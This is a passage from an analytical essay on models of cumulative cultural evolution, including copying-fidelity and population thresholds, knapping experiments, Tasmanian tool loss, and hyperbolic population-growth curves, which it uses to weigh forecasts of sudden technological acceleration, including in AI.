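Hominins may also have been more inventive than their tools suggest. In *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity*, Premo and Kuhn (2010) simulated 100 groups of 25 people on a grid. Each person has a version of some habit, such as a way of striking flakes, and the version doesn't affect survival. Learners copy someone in their own group and occasionally make a small mistake. In each generation some groups die out, and half the members of a neighbouring group move into each empty place.

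When groups died out more often, the whole population had fewer versions of the habit, neighbouring groups differed less, and the group that had changed most was closer to where everyone started. At the highest rate Premo and Kuhn tested, one group in ten died out each generation, so groups lasted about 250 years on average, assuming 25-year generations. The results resembled those for a population that copied very accurately and, on some measures, those for one in which everyone copied the majority. An archaeologist might think any of these populations was unusually conservative.

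The result is stronger for differences between regions than for change over time. Premo and Kuhn measured change by the group that had changed most. When extinctions leave most groups descended from the same few survivors, fewer separate histories can produce an extreme case, so this measure tends to fall. But each line of teachers and learners still accumulates mistakes at the same rate as it would without extinctions. Frequent extinctions can therefore help explain why handaxes look alike over huge areas, but they explain less convincingly why handaxes stayed alike for a million years.

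The model also leaves out learning between groups and covers only neutral habits. A useful improvement might spread to neighbouring groups before its inventors died out. Premo and Kuhn accept that their result does not rule out cognitive differences between early hominins and later people.

### A threshold in copying

In a threshold explanation based on transmission fidelity, culture cannot accumulate until people copy accurately enough. Suppose that each person who has a skill teaches one learner, who acquires it with probability f. The first person certainly has the skill, the next has it with probability f, the one after that with probability f², and so on. The expected number of people in the chain is

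1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f).

The chain averages 10 people at f = 0.90 and 20 at f = 0.95. This modest gain in accuracy halves the error rate and so doubles the life of the skill. At f = 0.99 the chain averages 100 people, or about 2,500 years.

This formula gives a curve that gets steeper but has no threshold. A threshold appears once people improve what they learn. If each person in the chain has a chance m of making an improvement that starts a new chain, the average chain produces m/(1 − f) improvements. With m at 1 in 15, that average is 0.67 at f = 0.90 and 1.33 at f = 0.95. Every line of improvements eventually dies out if the average is below 1, but some can go on indefinitely if it is above 1.

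*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) tested the idea with a simulation. A group starts with two of ten possible basic traits. At each of 5,000 events, it invents another basic trait, combines two traits, modifies one or loses one. Lewis and Laland represented better copying by a lower probability of loss, and found that small changes in that probability could start cumulative culture. The rate of invention from scratch seemed unimportant, and combination drove progress more than invention or modification did.

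The threshold arises because each event adds or removes one trait, so the stock tends to grow when losses make up less than half of the events. The group never accumulates many traits when 60 percent of events are losses, but at 40 percent it could gain about 1,000 by the end, provided it always has something left to modify or combine.

The argument that better copying alone leads to open-ended growth assumes that the balance between gains and losses stays the same however many traits the group has. In the simulations by Kolodny and colleagues, losses grow with the number of tools but the rate of new leaps does not, so better retention raises the plateau without removing it. Better copying leads to open-ended growth only if having more culture also helps people create more. Combining existing traits may well have that effect, in which case copying and combination together explain the rise.

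The number of learners matters too. If everyone with a skill teaches two people, the skill spreads on average whenever f is above 0.5. Early hominins may not have needed to copy very accurately to preserve simple flaking, if enough of them watched.

Longer procedures are harder to pass on intact. Someone who copies each step correctly 98.5 percent of the time will get a seven-step sequence entirely right about 90 percent of the time, but a 19-step sequence only about 75 percent of the time. If each person teaches only one other, the average life of the skill drops from ten people to four. *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information* (Madsen and Lipo 2014) simulates a related problem, in which nobody can learn a skill without first having its prerequisites. Groups built up richer sets of skills when teachers were more likely to supply the prerequisites a learner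 lacked.

The critical value may also depend on where a population starts. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* simulates brains and social learning evolving together. In its simulations, populations that already relied on social learning could develop cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded about 0.85, but populations that began with mostly solitary learners needed fidelity close to 1. Large brains use a lot of energy, and copying well brings little benefit when nobody nearby knows anything worth copying, so cumulative culture may be much harder to start than to sustain.

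### A threshold in population

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, derived a critical population size from a model of how people learn difficult skills. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount a, but results vary with a spread of b, so a few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment.

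For the distribution of results that Henrich assumed, the best of N people exceeds the average by b × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average copy falls short of the best person by a − 0.577b. It does slightly better than the typical copy because a few results are very good. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the difference between these two amounts:

Δz = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

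Skill improves when this is positive. Setting it to zero gives the critical number of learners:

N* = exp(a/b − 0.577)

The number of learners needed, N*, is about 227 for an easier skill with a/b at 6, about 616 at 7, and about 1,674 for a harder skill at 8. Each one-unit increase in a/b multiplies N* by about 2.7. Variation in mistakes helps, because if everyone makes the same mistake, there is nobody to copy who has avoided it.

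Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He put the later pool of learners at about 800. Under the formula, that pool could sustain skills with a/b up to about 7.3, while a pool of 4,000 could have sustained skills up to about 8.9. Bone tools became scarcer and cruder over several thousand years and then disappeared, while stone tools improved slightly. The model allows for both, since a fall in population can leave too few learners to sustain a hard skill but enough to sustain an easy one. Some archaeologists have argued instead that giving up particular tools and foods suited Tasmanian conditions.

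This threshold is linked to the one for copying, because better teaching lowers a, which lowers N*. A pool of 400 learners would slowly lose a skill if a/b were 7, but could improve it if teaching brought the ratio down to 6. An archaeologist who saw the skill take off could not tell from the tools whether the population had grown or the teaching had improved. In experiments, both seem to help. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews several that found more accumulation with teaching or language and in larger or partly connected groups.

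In Henrich's equation, skill declines in populations below the critical size and rises by the same amount in every generation in populations above it. The equation needs two additions to produce the full prehistoric pattern. Something must stop the decline to give a long flat stretch, and better skills must feed back into population or learning to give acceleration.

*Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi 2011) produces the flat stretch by assuming that complex skills are harder to learn. The loss in copying grows with the level of skill, so progress slows until gains and losses balance. The model therefore has a ceiling on skill for each population size instead of a single threshold. The ceiling is proportional to 0.577 + ln N, where N is the number of learners, so going from 1,000 learners to a million would not quite double it. A large rise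 would need something else, such as an innovation that makes learning easier. Mesoudi suggests that the difficulty of learning may now be holding back science. Over the twentieth century, the age at which inventors and Nobel prizewinners were most likely to do their great work rose from about 32 to 38.

The effect of population also depends on whom people copy. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that Henrich's result for losses still holds if skills follow a normal distribution, although the same loss requires a larger fall in population. But in a well-known simulation by Powell and colleagues, which used population growth to explain the later appearance of modern behaviour, the effect of population vanished when Vaesen let learners copy at random or follow the majority.

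Henrich's model assumes that everyone copies the most skilled person. This makes its explanation of skill losses cautious, because a population would lose skills faster if people chose worse teachers. But the assumption also makes gains easier, so population growth may have ended the stasis only if hominins were already good at recognising skill, which might have been the harder thing to evolve.

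### A threshold in the mind

A third kind of threshold concerns connections between ideas within one mind. *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (Gabora and Steel, 2017) applies mathematics from theories of the origin of life, in which molecules help one another form until the whole set sustains itself. In the model, memories and concepts replace the molecules, and one idea can help change another by bringing it to mind.

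The number of possible links grows faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas form 45 pairs, and 100 ideas form 4,950. If each pair has the same small chance of being similar enough to connect, the average number of links per idea rises as memory fills. Eventually this average passes a percolation threshold, and small separate clusters join into one large network.

In the standard mathematical model of a random network, a large cluster forms once the average item has more than one link. At 0.9 links per item, the largest cluster contains only a tiny share of a big network. At 1.1 links it contains about 18 percent of the items, and at 1.5 about 58 percent. Gabora and Steel do not use these figures, because real memories are not random networks, but the figures show how a small increase in links can greatly enlarge the largest cluster.

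In Gabora and Steel's model, when the rate at which ideas prompt one another is below a critical value, thought mostly follows outside events and any train of thought soon ends. Trains of thought become longer as the rate approaches that value. Above it, they add new ideas to memory, which creates more links and so more thinking. A mind can also have too many links, so that everything reminds it of everything else. Gabora and Steel suggest that larger brains stored memories in more detail, which gave those memories more features in common.

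This threshold seems too early to explain the end of the stasis. *Modeling a Cognitive Transition at the Origin of Cultural Evolution* (Gabora and Steel, 2020) places the mental change at the time of the first handaxes, about 1.76 million years ago, when the brain of *Homo erectus* was about 25 percent larger than that of the earlier *Homo habilis*. Over a million years of near-stasis followed. The ability to connect ideas may have been necessary for cumulative culture, but it evidently did not make tools improve quickly on its own. It is also impossible to measure how often one idea prompted another in the minds of people who lived a million years ago.

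### Different models, nearly the same curve

We can't tell from the shape of the stone record which of these models is right. In a simplified version of the record, the longest toolmaking sequence stays at about seven steps for a million years and ends at 19. In a threshold model, nothing changes until 600,000 years ago, and then toolmakers add two steps every 100,000 years. In a gradualist model, the number of steps above seven doubles about every 140,000 years throughout. When the threshold curve starts to rise, the gradualist curve has reached only 7.6 steps, and the two never differ by as much as four steps.

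The later sequences in Paige and Perreault's sample vary in length by much more than that. With a few dozen sites and uncertain dates, an archaeologist could easily fit either curve. The same problem arises with modern data. Steel and colleagues compare their model with world output over the past 2,000 years, and acknowledge that a simple growth process would look similar if its rate had stayed low and constant, then risen over a century or two.

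Several separate thresholds can also produce a smooth curve. In Henrich's model, each skill has its own critical population, above which it improves instead of declining. As the pool of learners grows from 200 to 5,000, it passes the critical population for skills with an a/b of 6, then 7, 8 and 9. An archaeologist who measured the whole toolkit might see only steady improvement.

The models differ more in what they imply about other evidence.

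| Model | Reversals | Regional differences | Lag between cause and effect | Warning signs before the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of tools: Steel and colleagues | Likely while the toolkit is small | Isolated regions take off at very different times | Very long, with no separate trigger | Slow growth in the number of tools |
| Rare leaps and shifting balances: Kolodny and colleagues | Follow the loss of a key innovation | Depend on who has the key innovation | Usually short compared with the wait | None before a leap, but much turnover during a balance |
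| Local extinctions: Premo and Kuhn | Frequent in single places | Small while groups often die out | Variety builds up slowly once groups survive | Longer-lived groups and more local variety |
| Accurate copying: Lewis and Laland | Follow a decline in teaching | Follow differences in teaching | Short, unless improvements are rare | Inventions last longer before they disappear |
| Population size: Henrich | Difficult skills disappear first | Large, connected populations lead | A few thousand years, unless growth stays near zero | More people, with easier skills improving first |
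| Connected ideas: Gabora and Steel | Unlikely without biological change | Small within one species | Possibly very long | Larger brains, with little sign in the tools |

Reversals such as the loss of the Howiesons Poort blades fit the models based on population, teaching or group survival better than a model based on a mental threshold. They are also hard to reconcile with a tipping point, which *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* (Bentley and O'Brien, 2012) defines as irreversible.

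Differences between regions could be very informative if archaeologists had enough sites. In the example from Steel and colleagues, chance alone makes the time to take-off vary by about 5 percent from run to run. Over 3.3 million years, that would put the take-offs of identical but isolated regions roughly 170,000 years apart. Starting with 12 tools instead of 10 would bring a region's take-off forward by about 250,000 years. If widely separated regions changed at nearly the same time, either ideas travelled between them or the changes had a common outside cause.

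*Greater than the sum of its parts* models populations that meet and exchange tools, using the same kind of scaling as Kolodny and colleagues. Under the N-squared rule, one connected population can sustain twice as many tools as two isolated halves combined, and eight times as many combinations of tools. Two regions might therefore both begin to change soon after coming into contact, even if neither population had grown or become cleverer.

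The lag matters most to the dispute over when cumulative culture began. Bentley and O'Brien stress that the effect of a tipping point may come long after the change that caused it, but not every model allows a lag of a million years. In Henrich's model, a population 10 percent above its critical size gains about 0.095b in skill per generation. At that rate, it would gain 7b in about 73 generations, or less than 2,000 years. That is as much as a typical learner loses when copying a skill for which a/b is 7. If cumulative culture did begin 1.8 million years ago, population size could account for the delay only by staying extremely close to the critical value or by repeatedly falling back below it. Slow combination allows a long delay much more easily, as does a sequence in which minds changed first and population growth or better teaching came much later.

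A threshold can give warning before it is crossed. Under the formula 1/(1 − f), chains get longer as copying improves, even while every chain still ends. Before the rise, an observer might therefore see local inventions die out after ten generations, then later ones after 20, then 50, while the general level of technology stayed flat. Victoria West flaking may have been one of these inventions, but archaeologists have dated too few of them, and too roughly, to tell whether they were lasting longer. Someone 700,000 years ago who wanted to make a better forecast than "more handaxes" would have had to find out how long such inventions survived, and even that would not have helped if the stasis was a wait for a lucky leap.

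## Tests with knappers, small societies and other species

The explanations based on copying and population assume that early hominins learned toolmaking from one another. If each toolmaker worked out how to flake stone alone, or was born with a tendency to flake it in a particular way, there were no chains of teachers and learners to lengthen, and a larger population would not have helped much.

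### Handaxes as a partly inherited habit

Corbey and colleagues argue that genes at least partly controlled the form of handaxes. Their main evidence is how little handaxes varied. People who copy an object by eye typically get its dimensions wrong by 3 to 5 percent, and the errors build up as one copy becomes the model for the next. If each toolmaker were off by 3 percent in a random direction, then after 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, the typical handaxe would be too large or too small by a factor of about 1.8. A 15-centimetre design would have become 27 or 8 centimetres long. Real handaxes vary less in size than that.

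Corbey and colleagues also point to handaxes from the Bose Basin in China, about 1,500 kilometres beyond the former eastern limit of known handaxes. They think it unlikely that hominins there kept in touch with handaxe makers far to the west, or passed on the method for generations without using it. Genes could have preserved a tendency to make handaxes until hominins found suitable stone.

Birds show that instinct can produce complicated objects. Long-tailed tits build round nests from thousands of pieces of lichen, moss and spiderweb with little or no cultural learning. Hand-raised New Caledonian crows make simple leaf tools without ever having seen one, but they don't make the more sophisticated ones that wild crows do. Handaxe makers might similarly have inherited the basic routine genetically and learned the details from others.

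Corbey and colleagues present their argument as a way to start a debate. They ran no experiment, and nobody has found a gene for making handaxes. They are right that copying errors occur however useful a tool is, but the errors will not keep building up if people discard handaxes that are too big to hold or too small to cut with. Separate invention could also explain the Chinese handaxes. Corbey and colleagues consider this less economical, but Moore and Perston got handaxe-like shapes by flaking stone at random, so repeated invention would not be very surprising.

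### Learning to knap, with and without a teacher

The case that toolmakers did not need to copy each other is stronger for the simpler tools that came before handaxes. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, 25 novices each worked alone for up to four hours with a glass hemisphere, a river cobble, a block of granite and a box containing a reward, its door held shut by a rope. All 25 discovered a knapping technique. The experimenters never mentioned cutting, but 22 of the novices made a cutting tool and used it unprompted. Two of them had never heard of stone tools, and they made their first cutting tools after 21 and 23 minutes.

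Tests with apes have given mixed results. Untrained orangutans have discovered one of the techniques, striking the core against a fixed hard surface. Chimpanzees, which are more closely related to humans, made no flakes in *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*.

The novices showed that people can start knapping without copying anyone, but they were modern adults who had used knives all their lives, and the glass was easy to flake. Their flakes also differed measurably from Oldowan ones, and the makers of some early Oldowan tools were clearly more skilled. Snyder and colleagues suspect that practice alone could close the gap, but four hours was too short to test this. The researchers suggest that early hominins had a "minimal culture", in which they learned from each other where to find good stone and what sharp edges were for, but each individual rediscovered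 how to make those edges.

Teaching speeds up learning. *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) compared five ways of learning to make Oldowan flakes, using 184 students at the University of St Andrews. The students learned in chains of up to five or ten people. A trained knapper taught the first student in each chain. Each student had five minutes to learn, then took a test, then taught the next student. Each method had six chains and 34 to 38 students in total. The figures below are estimates for the first student in a chain.

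| What the learner got | Usable flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Hits that produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tutor's finished flakes | 15.8 | 55% | 3% |
| A view of the tutor at work | 18.3 | 58% | 4% |
| Basic teaching, such as slower strikes and help with grip | 19.6 | 72% | 6% |
| Teaching with gestures | 21.7 | 72% | 7% |
| Teaching with gestures and speech | 25.2 | 73% | 10% |

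Watching an expert was barely better than seeing the flakes, perhaps because the strike is too quick for a beginner to see what matters about it. Speech roughly tripled the share of successful hits, but it may need gestures to be useful. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* describes an experiment with 71 knappers in which those given only spoken instructions did worse than those taught with gestures.

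Morgan and colleagues suggest that early hominins learned mainly by watching, which was too unreliable to spread improvements, and that this contributed to about 700,000 years of Oldowan stasis. The experiment supports part of this explanation, because some ways of learning passed on more skill than others, but skill did not accumulate along any chain. Even with speech, performance fell from student to student, and by the fifth it was about as low as with the other methods. Morgan and colleagues attribute this decline to the five-minute lessons and expect that longer practice would preserve the benefits of teaching. That seems likely, since real apprenticeships in knapping last for years, but it also means that we can infer little from the experiment about what a population could retain over many generations.

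All the students, including those who were not allowed to talk, also had modern brains and had used language all their lives. If teaching helped this much, it is odd that hominins took so long to evolve it. Morgan and colleagues reply that better communication may have evolved during the Oldowan without being sufficient on its own, because limits on planning, technical understanding or population also held toolmakers back. This is plausible, but with so many possible obstacles, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the explanation.

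The two knapping experiments are compatible, because a skill can be possible to discover alone and still be much quicker to learn from someone else. The main disagreement is over which situation early hominins were in, and testing modern students cannot settle that.

### What late copying would mean for the forecast

If early toolmakers relied mostly on instinct or rediscovery, the long stasis in toolmaking techniques was not a stasis of culture. The observer 700,000 years ago would have been extrapolating a trend that depended on biological evolution, and the forecast would have failed because a different process took over. Corbey and colleagues suggest a similar shift at the end of the Acheulean, when they think toolmaking came to depend more on social learning and less on genes.

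The prehistoric case would then be a weaker precedent for a sudden acceleration in AI. AI developers already build on one another's work, so today's trend already includes the full effect of cumulative culture, which had hardly started in the period behind the observer's trend. The case would still be a precedent for one process of improvement replacing another, but the million flat years would not indicate how often that happens.

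If hominins began copying late, the threshold explanations would also have to change. Hominins who rediscovered flaking in each generation would have been far below the point at which copying sustains a tradition, so a small gain in accuracy would not have started one.

The evidence does not require such a late date. The makers of the Victoria West cores struck the final blow from the same side nearly every time, which looks more like a shared method than a series of individual discoveries. Copying probably mattered in at least some places by 800,000 years ago. Its role is much less clear in the first million years of handaxes, and less clear still in the Oldowan.

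### Does a larger population keep more technology?

Laboratory experiments can test the population threshold directly. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 men play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or 16. The players were shown how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then tried to make them and could learn from others in their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, improved their tools more often and were more likely to keep making both tools.

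Henrich's model predicts this result, but the game also met the conditions the model assumes, because players could see who was doing well and copy that person. The largest group had 16 players, compared with the hundreds of learners in Henrich's calculations, and a laboratory session has no births, deaths or famines. Later experiments have not always found that having more people to learn from is better.

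Comparisons of real societies are messier. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, studied the fishing tools of ten island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Across all ten, doubling the population was associated with roughly a fifth more kinds of tool, but individual societies varied widely around that trend. Tikopia had 22 kinds for 1,500 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 for 8,000. The relationship is gradual, with no sign of a critical size below which technology collapses, though ten societies are too few to rule one out.

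*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) also found that, among 40 groups of farmers and herders, larger populations had more kinds of tools for getting food, and their tools were more complex.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that these two results are exceptions. They found eight studies that had tested population against at least one rival explanation, such as how often people moved or how risky their food supply was. Only the studies of Oceania and of the farmers and herders supported the population hypothesis. In four of the other six, complexity correlated only with measures of environmental risk. *Expanding the causal menu* cites another count, in which more than two-thirds of tests failed to support the population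 hypothesis. It adds that risk is the better predictor for hunter-gatherers, who apparently make more elaborate gear where one failed hunt could mean starvation.

Even the positive results may have another cause. Larger societies often have specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who get more practice at difficult skills. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither positive study controlled for specialization.

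Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the negative studies had measured the wrong population. The relevant population in the model is everyone who shares information, but the studies used census counts for groups that often had close contact with their neighbours. A band of 50 people who regularly visit 20 similar bands belongs to a pool of about 1,000, and counting it as 50 could easily hide a real effect.

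They also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues say that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, so a brilliant toolmaker elsewhere in the population makes little difference. Henrich and colleagues answer that people usually start with their parents and later copy someone more successful. Population size would matter even if such copying were rare. If learners copied the best toolmaker a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skill would change a tenth as fast, but the critical population would be the same.

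Henrich and colleagues are more convincing about the model, since an effect that disappears only when nobody ever copies a successful person is fairly robust. The evidence from real societies supports them much less. The population hypothesis does worst among hunter-gatherers, who are the closest living comparison for Stone Age people. These negative results may be uninformative if the relevant population is everyone who exchanges ideas, but then the hypothesis can't pass a test until someone measures that population, which nobody can do for hominins a million years ago.

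### Tasmania's bone points

Vaesen and colleagues also reject Henrich's explanation for the loss of bone tools in Tasmania. They say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago, and that the points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on a rough surface. Long afterwards, Tasmanians were still making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seagoing bark canoes, all of which seem harder to make.

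This is a serious problem for the Tasmanian example, because in Henrich's model difficult skills should disappear first. A shortage of skilled teachers can hardly explain why people forgot how to sharpen a bone but remembered how to build a canoe. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little depended on one case. That is fair about the general theory, but Tasmania was the best-known example of a population losing technology because it was too small. Without it, there is less reason to think that such losses kept the Stone Age static.

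### A threshold in ancient Colombia?

In *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability*, Fajardo, Riris and colleagues (2026) looked for a population threshold in the archaeological record. They collected 2,083 radiocarbon dates from Colombia and used the number from each period as a rough measure of human activity. They then fitted a model in which activity grew at one constant rate up to some date and at another afterwards. They estimated that the change came about 3,600 years ago, with a 95 percent range of roughly 3,800 to 3,300. The growth rate rose about thirteenfold, from about 0.8 percent a century to 11 percent.

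They then estimated when four technologies began. Plant management started about 11,700 years ago and pottery about 6,800 years ago, long before the change. Metalworking started about 3,700 years ago, and raised fields (planting beds built up above wet ground) about 3,500 years ago. Fajardo and colleagues interpret this as a threshold effect, with innovations coming one at a time and spreading slowly until enough people were in contact for them to arrive in clusters. They doubt that environmental stress was the cause, because neither of the later technologies began during unusually severe climate swings.

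The cluster consists of two technologies. If four technologies began at random times in the roughly 12,400 years the model covers, the chance that some pair started as close together as these two would be about one in six. The estimate for metalworking rests on seven dates and the estimate for raised fields on four, and the range for the start of raised fields is more than 1,700 years wide. Metalworking may not have been invented locally, since people near Lake Titicaca were working gold by about 4,000 years ago and Fajardo and colleagues think influences came from the south.

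The pair's coincidence with the change in growth is less impressive because the analysis began with an assumption about roughly when that change happened. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, an assumption about which answers are likely, and this prior centred the change on 3,500 years ago with a standard deviation of 200 years. The model was therefore very unlikely to date the change to 6,000 years ago. Like Paige's method for dating the upturn in toolmaking, it also cannot distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

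More activity doesn't necessarily mean more people, either. Fajardo and colleagues note that the clearest rises in the number of residents came later, from about 2,000 years ago in one region and 1,000 in several others. They suggest that the earlier change reflects closer contact between communities, which would fit Henrich's emphasis on the pool of learners. But radiocarbon dates cannot distinguish closer contact from more people or longer stays at each site. Even if the threshold is real, it separates two periods of modern humans who already had cumulative culture, so it may help explain why farming took thousands of years to lead to anything else, but not why handaxes lasted over a million years.

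### What other animals accumulate

If humans crossed a cognitive threshold, they should be able to do something that other animals cannot. Traditions alone probably don't set humans apart. Corbey and colleagues cite a comparison in which at least 65 behaviours varied between groups of chimpanzees, although researchers still disagree about how many of those differences are learned and how many are genetic.

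Some animals can also learn a skill that they cannot invent. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees a puzzle box for three months, and none solved it. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the solution. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges and colleagues (2024) found that about a third of untrained bees learned a two-step puzzle from trained ones, though no bee solved it alone.

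These results weaken the idea that only humans can learn skills from others that they could not have invented themselves. But people supplied the invention in both experiments, and the animals only had to pass it on. Neither the chimpanzees nor the bees added another step, as they would have to for their culture to accumulate.

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan, who led the comparison of teaching methods, and Marcus Feldman argue that accumulation and accurate transmission both occur elsewhere in nature. A young leafcutter ant queen, for instance, takes some of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and over millions of years the fungus inside the nests has become different from its wild relatives. Morgan and Feldman think human culture is special because it has no obvious limit. Other animals' traditions improve within a narrow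 range and then stop, perhaps because the animals cannot imagine long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals.

This distinction could reconcile two of the proposed dates for cumulative culture. Toolmakers 1.8 million years ago may already have accumulated techniques, but only up to about seven steps. Open-ended culture could have begun much later, around when Paige and Perreault find sequences significantly longer than their baselines. The idea fits the stone record well, but so does a population too small to sustain longer sequences, and we can't tell from stone tools whether the limit came from the mind or from the number of learners.

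Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi doubt that humans needed any special new ability. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), they argue that humans differ from other animals in how much information they can process, across memory, attention and learning, and that enough extra capacity makes new kinds of thought possible. A simple example shows how this could work. If a person has ten possible actions at each step, planning three steps ahead allows 1,000 plans and planning seven steps ahead allows ten million, so little more than doubling the capacity multiplies the number of plans by ten thousand. Most of those plans are useless, and nobody could consider them all, but some useful ones take more than three steps.

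If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, a gradualist explanation of the mind is compatible with a large change in what minds can do. The timing still needs explaining, because hominin brains were much larger than chimpanzees' long before tools began to improve quickly. Perhaps capacity had to reach the level needed for some particular skill, such as teaching a long procedure, which would be another kind of threshold.

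We can't learn from living animals how quickly any of this happened. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated more than six million years ago, and every other species on the human side is extinct. Humans now differ from chimpanzees in brain size, language, teaching, lifespan and the number of strangers they meet. Either a sudden new ability or a slow increase in capacity could have produced these differences.

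## What population and output series say about past accelerations

Population might show how quickly human abilities grew, which stone tools and living animals don't. Until about two centuries ago, a better way of getting food mostly led to more people instead of richer ones, so population can serve as a rough measure of technology. Economists have assembled series of population and world output (the value of everything people produce in a year) that go back a million years or more. Some think growth has followed a single accelerating curve, while others think it has switched a few times from one steady rate to a much faster one.

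### Where the early numbers come from

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) collected the population figures that much of the later work uses. The figures after 200 BC rest mainly on written records, such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and those from 10,000 to 200 BC on archaeology and anthropology. The three oldest figures come from a 1960 magazine article by Edward Deevey. For 300,000 BC, Deevey multiplied a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre by 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land to get about a million people. A density of 0.003 would give about 250,000.

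In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, David Roodman (2020) converted these populations into output. For 10,000 BC and earlier, he multiplied each population by $400 a year, an estimate of subsistence income per person in 1990 dollars. The earliest output figures therefore contain no information beyond the population guesses.

| Date | Population | World output (1990 dollars) | Error range |
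|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | $50 million | ±100% |
| 300,000 BC | 1 million | $400 million | ±100% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | $1.6 billion | ±100% |
| AD 1 | 168 million | $78 billion | ±75% |
| 1700 | 603 million | $397 billion | ±25% |

The error ranges come from a database for climate modellers, and its compilers did not say how confident they were in the ranges. Roodman extended the ±100 percent range to dates before 10,000 BC.

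DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present*, tried to estimate early incomes from population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. This method implies that average income rose by about a fifth between AD 1 and 1000. Roodman notes that Angus Maddison, whose work dominates historical output statistics, later estimated a slight fall.

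Published population series rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures, so this agreement is weak evidence that the series are right. DeLong makes the same point and mentions one estimate for 5000 BC that is eight times the others. The demographers Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, the source of most of Kremer's figures for years before 1900, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," as quoted by Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked (now called Coefficient Giving).

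### One accelerating curve

Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas. Everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. He also assumes that population grows until incomes fall back to subsistence, so better technology soon means more people. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size.

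Until the 1960s, the world's population generally grew faster as it got larger. In Kremer's simplest regression, each additional billion people is associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. Growth averaged less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then to AD 1, and 0.073 percent from AD 1 to 1600. Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another before 1500, and found that technology and population had grown faster in those that started with more people. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on how the world total changed over time.

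Roodman uses a more general equation, in which y is population or output:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

The constant s sets the overall speed, and B determines how much the growth rate depends on the size of y. If B is 0, the growth rate is always s and y doubles in the same time whatever its size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic. A larger y grows faster, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and the curve reaches infinity at some date T.

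Kremer's simplest model has B = 1, which gives the curve y = C/(T − t), where t is the date and C is a constant. The table below starts a million years before T, with y = 1.

| Years before T | y | Growth per year | Time to next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% | 500,000 years |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.001% | 50,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 years |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 50 years |

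y rises tenfold in the first 900,000 years and a hundredfold in the next 99,000. On an ordinary graph this looks like a very long stasis followed by a revolution, although the rule never changes. Models in which people combine old tools into new ones produce a similar shape for a similar reason.

It would have been very hard to notice this acceleration early. Suppose population had followed the curve and T was today. Population would have grown by a factor of 1.4 between 1.7 and 1.2 million years ago, and by a factor of 1.7 over the next half million years. An observer 700,000 years ago whose population figures might be wrong by a factor of two could not have distinguished this from steady growth. If they had extended the growth rate of that time, they would have predicted that population would less than triple by 10,000 years ago, but on the curve it grew seventyfold.

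Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before, compared with half as long when B is 1. The model also includes random shocks, such as plagues, that affect later growth. Starting from 2019 output, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047.

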